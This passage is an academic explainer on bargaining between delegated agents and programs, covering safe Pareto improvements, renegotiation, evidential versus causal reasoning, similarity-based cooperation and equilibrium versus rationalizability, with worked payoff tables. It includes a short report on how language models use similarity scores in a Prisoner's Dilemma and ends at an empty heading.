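The term "safe Pareto improvement" comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In its setting, players delegate a game to representatives and cannot, or will not, assign probabilities to how the representatives will play it. The players therefore look for changes to the representatives' instructions that help everyone no matter how the game would have gone.

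In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, each want to annex a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
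| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country wants to be the only one without an army, since it would be invaded and get −5 while the other got 5. So by default both representatives raise armies, and if both demand the desert, they fight.

Each country can instead instruct its representative to raise no army, provided the other country gives the same instruction. Both also tell their representatives to treat a clash without armies as worth −3. The representatives then face the same choices and payoffs as they would with armies, so they should make the same demands. But when both demand the desert, the countries actually get 1 each instead of −3.

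The argument assumes only that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another option no matter what the other representative does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Neither country has to estimate how likely war is. In the equilibrium where each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, war breaks out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the representatives would have fought every time, each country would gain 4.

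DiGiovanni and colleagues change two features of this setting. Their players do have probabilities and maximize expected utility, and each chooses her own program instead of agreeing on instructions with the other. They therefore have to show both that the players would gain by renegotiating and that each would choose a renegotiation program on her own, given what she believes about the other.

The original approach also has a gap, which the Center on Long-Term Risk credits Oesterheld with pointing out. The new instructions are better than telling the representatives to play the original game, but they may not be better than every other instruction a country could give. For example, Aliceland might prefer to commit its representative to demanding the desert. The renegotiation approach tries to close this gap by allowing any program as the default.

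Avoiding probabilities is also useful because players may disagree about what would have happened. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate this with the game of Chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see a coin toss over who swerves as an improvement. Drivers might also misstate their beliefs to get a better deal.

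In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution, the players commit to actions and payments that depend on the result of a "token game", and then play that game. Their choices in it have no other effect. In one version of Chicken, these commitments turn each payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. If both players dare, each gets −2 instead of −9. If only player 1 dares, the payoffs change from (5, 1) to (5, 3), which the players reach by choosing an outcome worth (8, 0) and having player 1 pay player 2 three units. Every outcome improves for at least one player and gets worse for neither, while the strategic structure stays the same. The players can therefore agree to the token game without agreeing on who would have swerved.

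*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the same idea to anyone choosing which game others will play. For example, an organization could use it to compare two sets of rules without first working out which of several equilibria each would produce.

### Would an opponent punish the offer?

The case for renegotiation in program games depends heavily on assumptions about players' beliefs. In 2024, Macé and colleagues called these assumptions "mild" and wrote that the result "places few requirements" on those beliefs. But in July 2026, they revised their summary to describe the assumptions as arguably strong.

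Lukas Finnveden objects to the way Algorithm 2 offers the floor. A program that adds its owner's projection makes this offer to any opponent that uses conditional sets, even one that has just turned down a reasonable deal, so such an opponent has less to lose by demanding more.

Suppose player 2 can agree to the coin toss in the Scheduling Game, which is worth 2, or insist on Slot 2. Let r be the probability that player 1's program gives in when an opponent insists. If it doesn't give in and makes no fallback offer, both get 0, so insisting is worth 3r to player 2. This is better than the coin toss only if r is more than 2/3. If player 1's program falls back to Slot 3 instead, insisting is worth

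3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r,

which is better than the coin toss if r is more than 1/2. When r is 0.6, player 2 should therefore accept the coin toss from a program without the fallback and insist on Slot 2 against one that has it. This is exactly the kind of response that Assumption 8 rules out.

Under the proposed repair, player 1's program would fall back to Slot 3 only if player 2's program had not demanded more because of the fallback. Insisting would then be worth 3r again, and player 2 would have no new reason to do it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, this repair appears straightforward, but the center's researchers still need to confirm it formally. Until they do, the argument for Assumption 8 is incomplete, although the theorem still follows if the assumption is true.

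The repair also requires player 1's program to work out how player 2's program would have responded to a version of player 1's program without the fallback. Programs can't always do this, even with full access to each other's code, as the unsettled pairings in the Prisoner's Dilemma show. One alternative is for an agent to give its successor a surrogate goal, which is a new goal meant to draw threats away from the original one. Opponents might then only have to check that the agent has changed its successor's goals, but it is not yet clear whether this is enough.

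Another objection is that opponents may not look closely enough to see what they would lose by demanding more. An agent that fears exploitation might avoid learning details about the other player and check only whether the other player's program uses safe Pareto improvements. It might then demand more from every program that does. It would still lose the fallback by doing so, which could leave it worse off. But it may not realize this if it doesn't know the terms of the offer, and player 1 can't rule out meeting such an agent.

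### Do players demand more when conflict is cheaper?

Even if no one punishes renegotiation, the prospect of it may change the defaults that players choose. A safe Pareto improvement makes both players better off than they would have been with the same defaults alone. That benefit isn't guaranteed if a player picks a more aggressive default because a clash will now do less harm.

In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that player 2 is flexible. Without renegotiation, holding out for Slot 1 is worth only 0.6 to her, so she concedes and gets 1, while a firm player 2 gets 3. If player 1 instead expects firm opponents to renegotiate to Slot 3, holding out is worth 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so she no longer concedes. When player 2 is firm, they now meet in Slot 3. Player 1 gets 1, as before, but player 2 gets 1 instead of 3.

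A player in player 2's position might therefore refuse to take part unless the other side's demands meet some condition. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two:

- **Participation independence:** a player makes the same demands as she would if the other player did not take part in the safe Pareto improvement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** a player makes the same demands as she would if she had known in advance that the other player would not take part.

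Player 1 meets the first condition in this example. The players choose their programs independently, so she would have held out for Slot 1 whether or not player 2's program renegotiated. She fails the second condition, because she would have conceded if she had known that player 2 would not renegotiate.

The first condition holds automatically in the setting of DiGiovanni and colleagues, and together with the belief assumptions it is enough for each player to prefer renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled whether players should also insist on the second. They might do so because, in the example, player 2 would have gotten 3 by convincing player 1 beforehand that its program would never renegotiate.

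That option is missing from the program game because both players commit at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument for renegotiation does not depend on simultaneous commitment, but says this needs more careful checking because a player who commits first may be able to influence what the other does.

The proofs also hold player 1's beliefs about player 2 fixed while she compares her own programs. According to Macé and colleagues, this requires each player either to think that her choice of commitment is almost no evidence about the other's, or to ignore whatever evidence it provides. If player 1's choice did change her beliefs, one program could do at least as well as another against every possible opponent and still have a lower expected payoff, because choosing it would make her think the worse opponents were more likely.

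## Treating one's own choice as evidence about the opponent

Alice's program can penalize Bob for looking at her code or for submitting a program that backs down. But perhaps the two could avoid a clash without seeing any of each other's programs, if each knows that the other reasons in nearly the same way. If Bob then settles on a moderate demand, he can infer that Alice has probably done the same.

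### Conditional beliefs

This proposal changes the formula for the value of a program. Until now, player 1's belief β₁(p₂) has stayed the same whichever program she considered submitting, as it does in the work of DiGiovanni and colleagues. She now uses β₁(p₂ | p₁), the probability that player 2 submits p₂ given that she herself submits p₁:

V₁(p₁) = Σ β₁(p₂ | p₁) × U₁(p₁, p₂).

As before, player 2's program may return a different action when player 1 submits a different program. Now player 1's choice also changes which program she expects player 2 to have submitted.

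Philosophers disagree about whether she should count this second effect. Under evidential decision theory she should, because her choice is evidence about player 2's. Under causal decision theory she should count only what her choice causes, and it has no influence on which program player 2 submits. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, illustrate the dispute with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who always make the same decision. If player 1 cooperates, she can expect player 2 to cooperate too, so evidential decision theory favors cooperating. Causal decision theory favors defecting, because defecting earns her more whatever player 2 does.

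### Reading code does not require conditional beliefs

DiGiovanni argues that programs such as MIRROR can cooperate even if their owners do not reason evidentially. A causal reasoner who can only cooperate or defect will defect, but if she can submit a program, her choice influences her opponent's action because the opponent's program reads hers.

Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will submit MIRROR with probability m and otherwise a program that always defects. With Howard's payoffs, her expected payoff is 2m + (1 − m) = 1 + m if she submits MIRROR and 1 if she always defects. She uses the same m in both calculations, so this is the ordinary expected-payoff formula with a fixed belief. The same formula applies to programs that cooperate after finding a proof.

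Conditional beliefs matter when the opponent's program can't respond to one's choice, or when each player has reasons not to let her own program respond, as with Alice and Bob.

### How similar must the players be?

Suppose the players in the Scheduling Game each choose a slot without reading anything about the other. Player 1 thinks that with probability c, player 2 reasons exactly as she does. If so, player 2 demands its favorite slot when she demands hers, and picks Slot 3 when she does. Otherwise, player 2 concedes half the time, demands its favorite slot the other half, and never picks Slot 3.

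If player 1 demands Slot 1, she gets nothing from an opponent who reasons as she does, because both hold out. She gets 3 from half of the others, so demanding is worth

3 × 0.5 × (1 − c) = 1.5(1 − c).

If she picks Slot 3, she gets 1 from an opponent who reasons as she does and nothing from the others, so her expected payoff is c. Slot 3 is the better choice when c > 1.5(1 − c), which simplifies to c > 0.6.

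| c | Value of demanding Slot 1 | Value of Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

Conceding is never best for a player who reasons this way. A similar opponent would concede too, and the two would fail to coordinate, so conceding is worth only 0.5(1 − c).

A causal reasoner might also choose Slot 3, but she has to predict separately what similar opponents will do. If c is 0.9 and she thinks they will all pick Slot 3, she picks it too, and her prediction is right about opponents who share it. If she thinks they will all hold out, conceding is worth 0.95 to her and demanding Slot 1 only 0.15, so she concedes. But opponents who share that prediction will also concede, so the prediction is wrong about them. The evidential reasoner doesn't need a separate prediction, because her expectations of similar opponents change with her choice.

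The threshold depends heavily on how often dissimilar opponents concede. If they concede with probability k instead of one half, demanding is worth 3k(1 − c). For k = 0.9, Slot 3 is better only if c is above about 0.73.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs, a player gets 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if she defects. An opponent who decides independently therefore adds the same amount to the value of either choice. This amount cancels when the choices are compared, so cooperating is better whenever 2c > 1. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, finds the same cancellation in a model that divides other agents into those who share one's decision procedure and those who act independently. The cancellation doesn't occur in the Scheduling Game because what player 1 gains from an independent opponent depends on whether the two players' slots match.

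The example also assumes that reasoning "exactly as I do" means that both players demand their own favorite slots. If player 1 instead thought that a similar opponent would pick the same slot as she does, demanding Slot 1 would be worth 3c + 1.5(1 − c), and she would demand it whatever c was. Player 2 could reason the same way about Slot 2, and then they would not meet.

The table also leaves out randomizing. If player 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to demand or concede, a similar opponent tosses its own coin, and they meet half the time. The toss is worth 1 to her against either kind of opponent, more than Slot 3 is worth for any c below 1. So even players who are almost sure they think alike might choose to randomize, although they would then miss the meeting half the time. The coin toss is less attractive if missing the meeting has a negative payoff. If that payoff were −2 for each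 player, the toss would be worth 0, and Slot 3 would be better once c was above 2/3.

### Correlation does not settle the dispute

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) defines a solution concept based on conditional beliefs. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over both players' actions in which every action a player might take has the highest expected payoff, given what that action indicates about the other player.

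Spohn argues that something in the players' shared situation could produce such a correlation by shaping both decisions, although the correlation may look like a causal loop in which each choice influences the other. Each player remains free to break the connection.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, and no other one is better for either player. Bargaining is less tidy. One of Spohn's examples has the structure of the Scheduling Game without Slot 3, except that a player's favorite is worth 2. Meeting in either slot is a dependency equilibrium, but so is the following distribution:

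| | Player 2 holds out | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 holds out** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Player 1 concedes** | 0 | 1/3 |

The players' choices are perfectly correlated, which ensures that they never reach an agreement. If player 1 holds out, she can be sure that player 2 is holding out too, and if she concedes, she can be sure that player 2 is also conceding. She gets nothing either way, so she has no reason to prefer one choice to the other.

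When the correlation helps, the players still have to choose among the good outcomes. Spohn proves that any single outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extends this result to players who are unsure of each other's values, and applies it to agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but might cooperate because they are similar. In this model, the agents reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and choosing the weights is itself a bargaining problem.

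### Will capable agents reason alike?

The argument for a high c assumes that capable agents converge on the best methods for solving a problem. If there is one best way to bargain, agents capable enough to enter high-stakes negotiations might all find it. Each could then treat its own decision to make a fair demand as strong evidence that the others would do the same.

DiGiovanni accepts that convergence is plausible for many problems, but doubts it for bargaining. How well a bargaining method works depends on the opponent, so agents that have dealt with different opponents, or that start with different expectations about them, may learn different methods. Agents might also have to bargain before they are capable enough to find the best method.

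Agreeing on a decision theory would not be enough either. Two agents may both maximize expected utility given their own choice but model the situation differently, focus on different evidence, or use different shortcuts when exact calculation is too hard. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni adds that they may have different information when they commit.

In the Scheduling Game, two players who use the same decision theory and agree on how likely they are to reason alike can still fail to coordinate if they disagree about how often dissimilar opponents concede. Suppose both use the evidential formula and put c, the probability that they reason alike, at 0.65. Player 1 thinks dissimilar opponents concede 90% of the time, while player 2 thinks they concede half the time. Both expect 0.65 from Slot 3. Demanding is worth about 0.95 to player 1, so she demands, but only about 0.53 to player 2,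 who picks Slot 3.

DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents may instead form several clusters, with similarity alone letting each agent predict only the members of its own cluster. If there were ten equally large clusters and player 1 had no idea which one player 2 belonged to, her c would be 0.1. Under the original assumption about dissimilar opponents, demanding Slot 1 would then be worth 1.35 to her, and demanding Slot 3 only 0.1.

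Agents may also have a reason to become less alike, because each may want to keep its demand independent of the other's. A high c is therefore hard to sustain among agents who can change how they make decisions.

Even when the players' choices are correlated, a player may learn nothing new about her opponent from her own choice. Suppose a cautious temperament leads both players to pick Slot 3. If player 1 knows she is cautious, she already has the evidence her caution provides about player 2, and demanding Slot 1 would not change it. DiGiovanni uses this argument, known as the Tickle Defense, against supposed everyday examples of evidential reasoning, such as a job candidate who acts boldly because boldness is correlated with success.

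### Objections from readers

DiGiovanni's 2023 essay also denies that agents who reason causally will lose out to those who don't, since a causal reasoner can commit in advance to any profitable policy. A commenter called interstice replied that this concedes the point, because if causal reasoners commit to acting like followers of logical decision theory, there is pressure to reason that way. Logical decision theory treats one's choice as fixing the output of every instance of the same decision procedure.

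Their main example was a bet on a fair coin. An agent who is disposed to pay $100 if the coin lands one way receives $10,000 if it lands the other way. Interstice pointed out that a causal reasoner would commit to paying before the toss, because the bet is worth $4,950 on average. DiGiovanni agreed that committing helps when it influences how others treat the agent. But an agent who is asked for the $100 without an earlier chance to commit gains nothing by paying. Similarly, Bob's private decision to be fair does not help him if Alice locks in her demand without observing it.

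Another commenter, Chris_Leong, argued that if causal reasoners often turn themselves into followers of logical decision theory, causal decision theory is being outcompeted. DiGiovanni answered that causal reasoners have no incentive to adopt all of logical decision theory, only the commitments that influence others.

Interstice also questioned whether agents need to reason similarly to make fair demands. An agent might read its opponent's code and see that the opponent will refuse a high demand, or learn from experience that most agents accept only fair terms. DiGiovanni called both possibilities important, but noted that an agent committed to a high demand could likewise expect anyone who reads its code to give in. And if some opponents might be committed to high demands, always insisting on fair terms is risky too. These replies show that convergence is not guaranteed, which is all DiGiovanni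 claims, but they leave open how common it would be.

### Agents that observe how similar they are

The players so far have had to guess c. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) instead study a setting where each player submits a policy that observes a single, possibly noisy number indicating how different the two policies are, then chooses an action.

One example is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if she defects. Each player submits a threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. A player's policy cooperates if her observed difference is no higher than her threshold.

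If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose player 1 lowers her threshold to 0.8 to defect more. The gap is now 0.2, so her policy defects 40% of the time, but player 2's now defects 20% of the time. She gets 3 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.8, which is 0.2 less than before.

By changing her threshold, player 1 changes the number that player 2's policy observes, so she doesn't need to treat her choice as evidence here. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately analyze the game from the point of view of the people who submit the policies, which avoids the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning.

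They prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, similarity can support any outcome that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself against a hostile opponent. In the Scheduling Game, these outcomes include meeting in any of the three slots, so the players could still disagree about which to aim for. A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the best equilibrium is equally good for both players. The Scheduling Game fails one of these conditions, which is that each player's action must contribute a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does.

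Policies may also need help learning to cooperate this way. Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual defection gives each player −5 and mutual cooperation −1. When each network just learned to respond to the other, they generally ended in mutual defection. In other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents. Of these 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77.

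Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a score from 0 to 100% for their similarity to the other player and asked them to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached a level somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, while others treated the other player's decision as independent of their own.

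The models also relied on meaningless scores. When the researchers said they had computed the score from random die rolls or coin tosses, only two of the five models tested identified it as noise, and those two still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. A bargainer that made the same mistake could put c above the threshold and pick Slot 3 against an opponent whose reasoning was unrelated to its own.

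## Equilibrium, rationalizability and beliefs about programs

The earlier examples used whatever beliefs made the arithmetic clear. Game theorists usually limit beliefs by adopting a solution concept, a rule for deciding which combinations of strategies are reasonable predictions. Four solution concepts apply naturally to program games, and they differ mainly in how wrong a player can be about her opponent's program.

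| Solution concept | What each player believes about the other's program | Prediction for the Scheduling Game |
|---|---|---|
| Program equilibrium | The truth | Many outcomes, including a meeting in any slot, but never a certain clash |
| Bayesian Nash equilibrium | The truth about how it depends on the other player's private information, but not what that information is | The same as program equilibrium if there is no private information |
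| Rationalizability | Anything that fits with both players being rational and knowing this about each other | Any pair of slots, including a certain clash |
| Subjective equilibrium | Anything | Any pair of slots, including a certain clash |

### The folk theorem for program games

In a program equilibrium, each player's program is best against the program the other player actually submits. Tennenholtz proves that such equilibria can produce any payoffs the players can reach, as long as each player gets at least the amount her opponent can't stop her from getting.

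In the Scheduling Game, this minimum is 3/7. Suppose player 1's program picks Slot 1 with probability 1/7, and Slots 2 and 3 with probability 3/7 each. She then gets 3/7 on average whichever slot player 2's program returns: 3 × 1/7 for Slot 1, and 1 × 3/7 for Slot 2 or Slot 3. Player 2's program can read these probabilities in her code, but it can't reduce her average payoff below 3/7 unless it can predict the draw. She can't guarantee herself more than 3/7 either, because if player 2 uses the same probabilities, each of her slots gives her 3/7 on average. Player 2's minimum is also 3/7.

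The proof extends the text-matching program from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players submit the same text, which names a target outcome. Each program plays its owner's part of the target if the other program's text matches its own. Otherwise, it picks slots with the probabilities that hold the other player to 3/7. A player who switches to a different program therefore gets at most 3/7, and has no reason to switch if the target gives her at least that much.

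By this construction, meeting in any of the three slots is a program equilibrium outcome. Much worse outcomes also qualify. For example, the shared text could make both programs pick a slot at random, with equal probability. The players would then meet only a third of the time and get 5/9 each on average. In the base game, a player facing a random opponent could raise her average payoff to 1 by switching to her favorite slot, but in the program game, switching means the texts no longer match, which leaves her with at most 3/7.

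Results like this are called folk theorems. The best-known one concerns repeated games. As *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) explains, patient players who repeat a game can sustain any payoffs above the same kind of minimum by threatening to punish each other in later rounds. Programs make the threat work in a one-round game because they can detect a deviation before they act.

In Tennenholtz's version, the players' programs randomize separately, so they can't toss a shared coin to choose between Slots 1 and 2. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* credits Kalai and colleagues with a more general folk theorem that covers such coordinated randomization.

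The folk theorem is of limited help in bargaining because it allows many equilibria and selects none of them. Its proof also relies on comparing texts, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) points out, so the players have to submit the same text. Suppose player 1 submits the text for Slot 1 and player 2 submits the text for Slot 2. Each program belongs to an efficient equilibrium, but each finds a mismatch and starts punishing the other. They then meet only about 31% of the time, and each player gets only 3/7 on average.

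Hu and Kaneko (2012), in *Critical Comparisons between the Nash Noncooperative Theory and Rationalizability*, describe this problem in general terms. They call a set of equilibria interchangeable if the players still end up in equilibrium when each plays her part of a different one. If all of a game's equilibria are interchangeable, a player can rely on Nash's theory to choose a strategy, because any of her equilibrium strategies will do. But she can't work out from the theory which equilibrium to aim for when they aren't interchangeable, as in the Scheduling Game.

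Hu and Kaneko think this shows that such games need further principles, not that it is a defect. They mention symmetry and Pareto efficiency, which economists often use. In the Scheduling Game, symmetry favors Slot 3, the only slot that treats the players alike, but Slot 3 is inefficient. A shared coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 satisfies both principles, though only if the players agree to be bound by them.

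### Uncertainty about private information

Bayesian Nash equilibrium seems better suited to bargaining because it lets the players be uncertain about each other. Each player has private information, such as how badly she needs an agreement. Her strategy is a rule for what to do given each thing she might privately know. In equilibrium, each player's rule is a best response to the other's.

For example, suppose the players in the Scheduling Game choose slots directly, without programs. Each has a 40% chance of being desperate, which means that she loses 6 if the meeting fails. Otherwise she is relaxed and loses nothing. Only the player herself knows which she is. Consider the rule "hold out if relaxed, concede if desperate". If the other player follows it, the choices are worth the following:

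| | Value of holding out | Value of conceding |
|---|---|---|
| **Relaxed player** | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| **Desperate player** | 3 × 0.4 − 6 × 0.6 = −2.4 | 1 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4 = −1.8 |

Against an opponent who follows the rule, a relaxed player does better by holding out and a desperate one by conceding, so the rule is a best response to itself. Two players who both follow it miss the meeting 52% of the time, either because both are relaxed or because both are desperate.

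This explains some failed bargains, but the players still know each other's rules exactly. The same game has another equilibrium, in which player 1 always holds out and player 2 always concedes. If player 1 expects this equilibrium and player 2 expects the reverse, both hold out and they clash, whatever their private information.

DiGiovanni considers Bayesian Nash equilibrium an improvement on ordinary Nash equilibrium, but says it still leaves out players' uncertainty about which program the other has chosen. It models uncertainty about private information, which players don't choose. An analyst could add uncertainty about the chosen program, but that means giving each player a belief over programs, and the analyst then has to explain where that belief comes from.

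### Which programs could a rational player submit?

Rationalizability drops the assumption that players know each other's strategies. Two economists developed it independently and published it in the same issue of *Econometrica*. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) derives it from two premises. Players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, and it is common knowledge that every player maximizes expected utility given her beliefs. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

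A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the opponent's strategy, where that belief assigns positive probability only to strategies that the opponent could justify in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without programs, only defecting is rationalizable, because cooperating is not a best response to any belief.

*Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) shows that rationalizable strategies don't always form a Nash equilibrium. In one of Bernheim's examples, the only equilibrium gives each of two players a payoff of 3. Each player also has two other rationalizable strategies. If both use only those and are equally good at outguessing each other, they each get 3.5 on average, so they might prefer to avoid the equilibrium.

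To see whether rationalizability rules out a clash in the Scheduling Game, give each player three programs. The firm program always returns its owner's favorite slot, and the yielding program always returns the other player's favorite. The flexible program is the one from earlier, which gives way only to the exact text of the other player's firm program. The nine pairings have these payoffs:

| | Player 2 firm | Player 2 yielding | Player 2 flexible |
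|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 firm** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 yielding** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 flexible** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 can justify each of her programs:

- The firm program is best if she is sure that player 2 is flexible. It gets her 3, the most she can get in this game.
- The yielding program is best if she is sure that player 2 is firm. It gets her 1, and nothing gets more against a firm program.
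- The flexible program is best if she thinks player 2 is equally likely to be firm or yielding. It gets her 2 on average, because it does as well as possible against both.

No program outside the table would do better given these beliefs. The same is true for player 2, with the slots reversed.

Each belief includes only programs that the other player could justify, so all six programs are rationalizable. Player 1 might reason, "Player 2 can't tell whether I'll be firm or yielding, and so will be flexible." Player 2 might reason the same way about Player 1. Both then submit their firm programs and get nothing, although each is rational and neither doubts that the other is.

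Rationalizability is stricter than subjective equilibrium, as DiGiovanni and colleagues note, because a subjective equilibrium lets player 1 expect a program that player 2 would never have a reason to submit. But in the Scheduling Game, rationalizability allows just as many outcomes. The program "always Slot 3" is best for player 1 if player 1 expects player 2 to submit a program that returns Slot 3 against that exact text and Slot 2 against everything else. Player 2 could justify this second program by expecting player 1 to yield. All the constant programs are therefore rationalizable, and so is every pair of slots.

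In Hu and Kaneko's account, Nash's theory requires a player's choice to be best against *all* her predictions about what the other player might reasonably do, while rationalizability requires it to be best against at least one. Holding out for Slot 1 meets the weaker requirement because player 2 might concede, but it fails the stronger one if player 1 thinks player 2 might instead hold out.

They prefer Nash's theory because they think it respects each player's free will. A player who prepares for everything the other might reasonably do treats the other as free to choose. They think rationalizability fits better with determinism, because its usual justification starts from a complete description of what the players do and believe. This objection to rationalizability is serious if we want to advise a player, but it matters less if we want to explain why a bargain failed, because we would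 have to describe the players' beliefs anyway.

### The case for equilibrium

If rational players can clash, a defender of equilibrium has to explain how they would come to hold accurate beliefs. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) works out what the players would have to know. It first observes that players are in a Nash equilibrium if each is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do.

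Their theorem for two players assumes less. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities she assigns to the other player's possible choices. If both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, where the conjecture about player 2 is treated as player 2's randomized strategy.

These conditions would rule out the earlier clash, in which each player thought the other was equally likely to be firm or flexible. If player 1 knew that player 2 believed this about her, she would know that only the firm program made sense for player 2, and she could no longer give the flexible program a probability of 1/2.

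However, the theorem implies that the players' conjectures form an equilibrium, but their actual choices need not. Suppose the players can submit only firm or flexible programs, and each thinks the other is flexible with probability 1/4. Being firm is then worth 3 × 1/4 and being flexible is worth 1 × 3/4, so each player is indifferent between them. Both may therefore submit firm programs even if they know each other's conjectures. If each independently submits a flexible program with probability 1/4, they miss the meeting five times out of eight.

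It is also hard to see how bargainers would learn each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who knows what the salesman expects of her because she knows his statistics about customers, though they don't want to make too much of this story. No such statistics exist for two new programs meeting for a single bargain, and the conditions for equilibrium are even stronger with three or more players.

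DiGiovanni also objects that the arguments for equilibrium assume players would use any information that made their beliefs more accurate. But a bargainer may prefer to stay uncertain until she has committed, since an opponent who expects her to adapt can demand more. If she learned enough to make equilibrium a sensible prediction, she might end up in an equilibrium that is worse for her. DiGiovanni knows of no standard justification for equilibrium that explicitly accounts for this incentive.

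Players might reach equilibrium by talking before they play. Bernheim points out that a nonbinding agreement means little unless it is an equilibrium, because otherwise someone would want to break it. Once the players agree on an equilibrium, each can expect the other to keep to it. But Bernheim notes that the talks are presumably a game themselves, so this argument may assume what it needs to prove. In the Scheduling Game, the agreement would have to name a slot, which is what the players disagree about.

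**Learning.** Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) shows that players of a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs meet a condition like the "grain of truth" described earlier. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that such a condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Roughly, if both players can learn to predict a wide and similar range of strategies, then in many repeated games at least one player's best response to her beliefs falls outside the range her opponent can learn to predict.

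Bernheim objects to the idea that repetition leads players to the equilibrium of the original game. If they don't realize that they are repeating it, nothing connects one round to the next. If they do realize it, they are playing a larger game, and each player still chooses her strategy for that game without seeing the other's. The folk theorem for repeated games adds to the difficulty, because the larger game has many equilibria.

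A player might also predict her opponent by introspection, imagining herself in the opponent's position. Pearce replies that this works only if there is exactly one rational choice, which game theorists often assume without deriving it from the players' rationality. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 can imagine being player 2 and find good reasons to choose any of its three programs. This tells her what player 2 might do, but not how likely each program is. Introspection also helps her only if the two players reason alike.

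Human behavior may not be good evidence that capable software agents will play equilibria. DiGiovanni says people regularly depart from equilibrium even in games with far fewer strategies than a program game, but doesn't cite particular experiments. Bernheim mentions a small literature, and a larger body of informal argument, that rejects equilibrium as a description of behavior. Even strong evidence that people play equilibria in familiar games might not carry over to bargaining between programs. Pearce developed rationalizability partly for situations without precedent, such as a nuclear war between superpowers, where players can't rely on what usually happens.

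These objections show only that we can't assume players will reach an equilibrium just because they are rational. They may still reach one by accident, without knowing much about each other, as Aumann and Brandenburger note. In the Scheduling Game, for instance, player 1 might be firm because she expects player 2 to be yielding, and happen to meet a flexible program.

### Treating opponents as uncertain facts

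The alternative is to treat a game as an ordinary decision. Stalnaker holds that an opponent's choice is like any other uncertain fact. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had defended a similar position in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). On their view, it matters a good deal whether a player will play the game once or many times, because repetition gives her evidence, but much less whether she has one opponent or several.

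This view separates the quality of a decision from the quality of the beliefs behind it. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno defines a choice as rational if it is optimal given the decision maker's preferences and beliefs. The preacher Harold Camping predicted that God's elect would be taken up into heaven in May 2011, and some followers sold their homes because they believed him. They acted rationally by this definition. Calling them irrational requires a stronger definition, under which their beliefs must also be reasonable.

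Bonanno applies the definition to a coordination game much like the Scheduling Game. Each player picks the action that suits the other, mistakenly believing that the other plans to pick it too. As a result, both get nothing, although neither could have expected to do better with a different action, given what they believed.

As noted earlier, the main drawback of this approach is that it can accommodate any result unless we also limit what the players can believe. Predicting a program equilibrium in the Scheduling Game at least rules out a certain clash. Assuming common knowledge of rationality doesn't narrow the outcomes, because every pair of slots is rationalizable. DiGiovanni accepts that it is hard to work out which beliefs are plausible, but says that falling back on Nash equilibrium because it is easier to analyze is like searching under a streetlight.

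### Which beliefs could we rule out?

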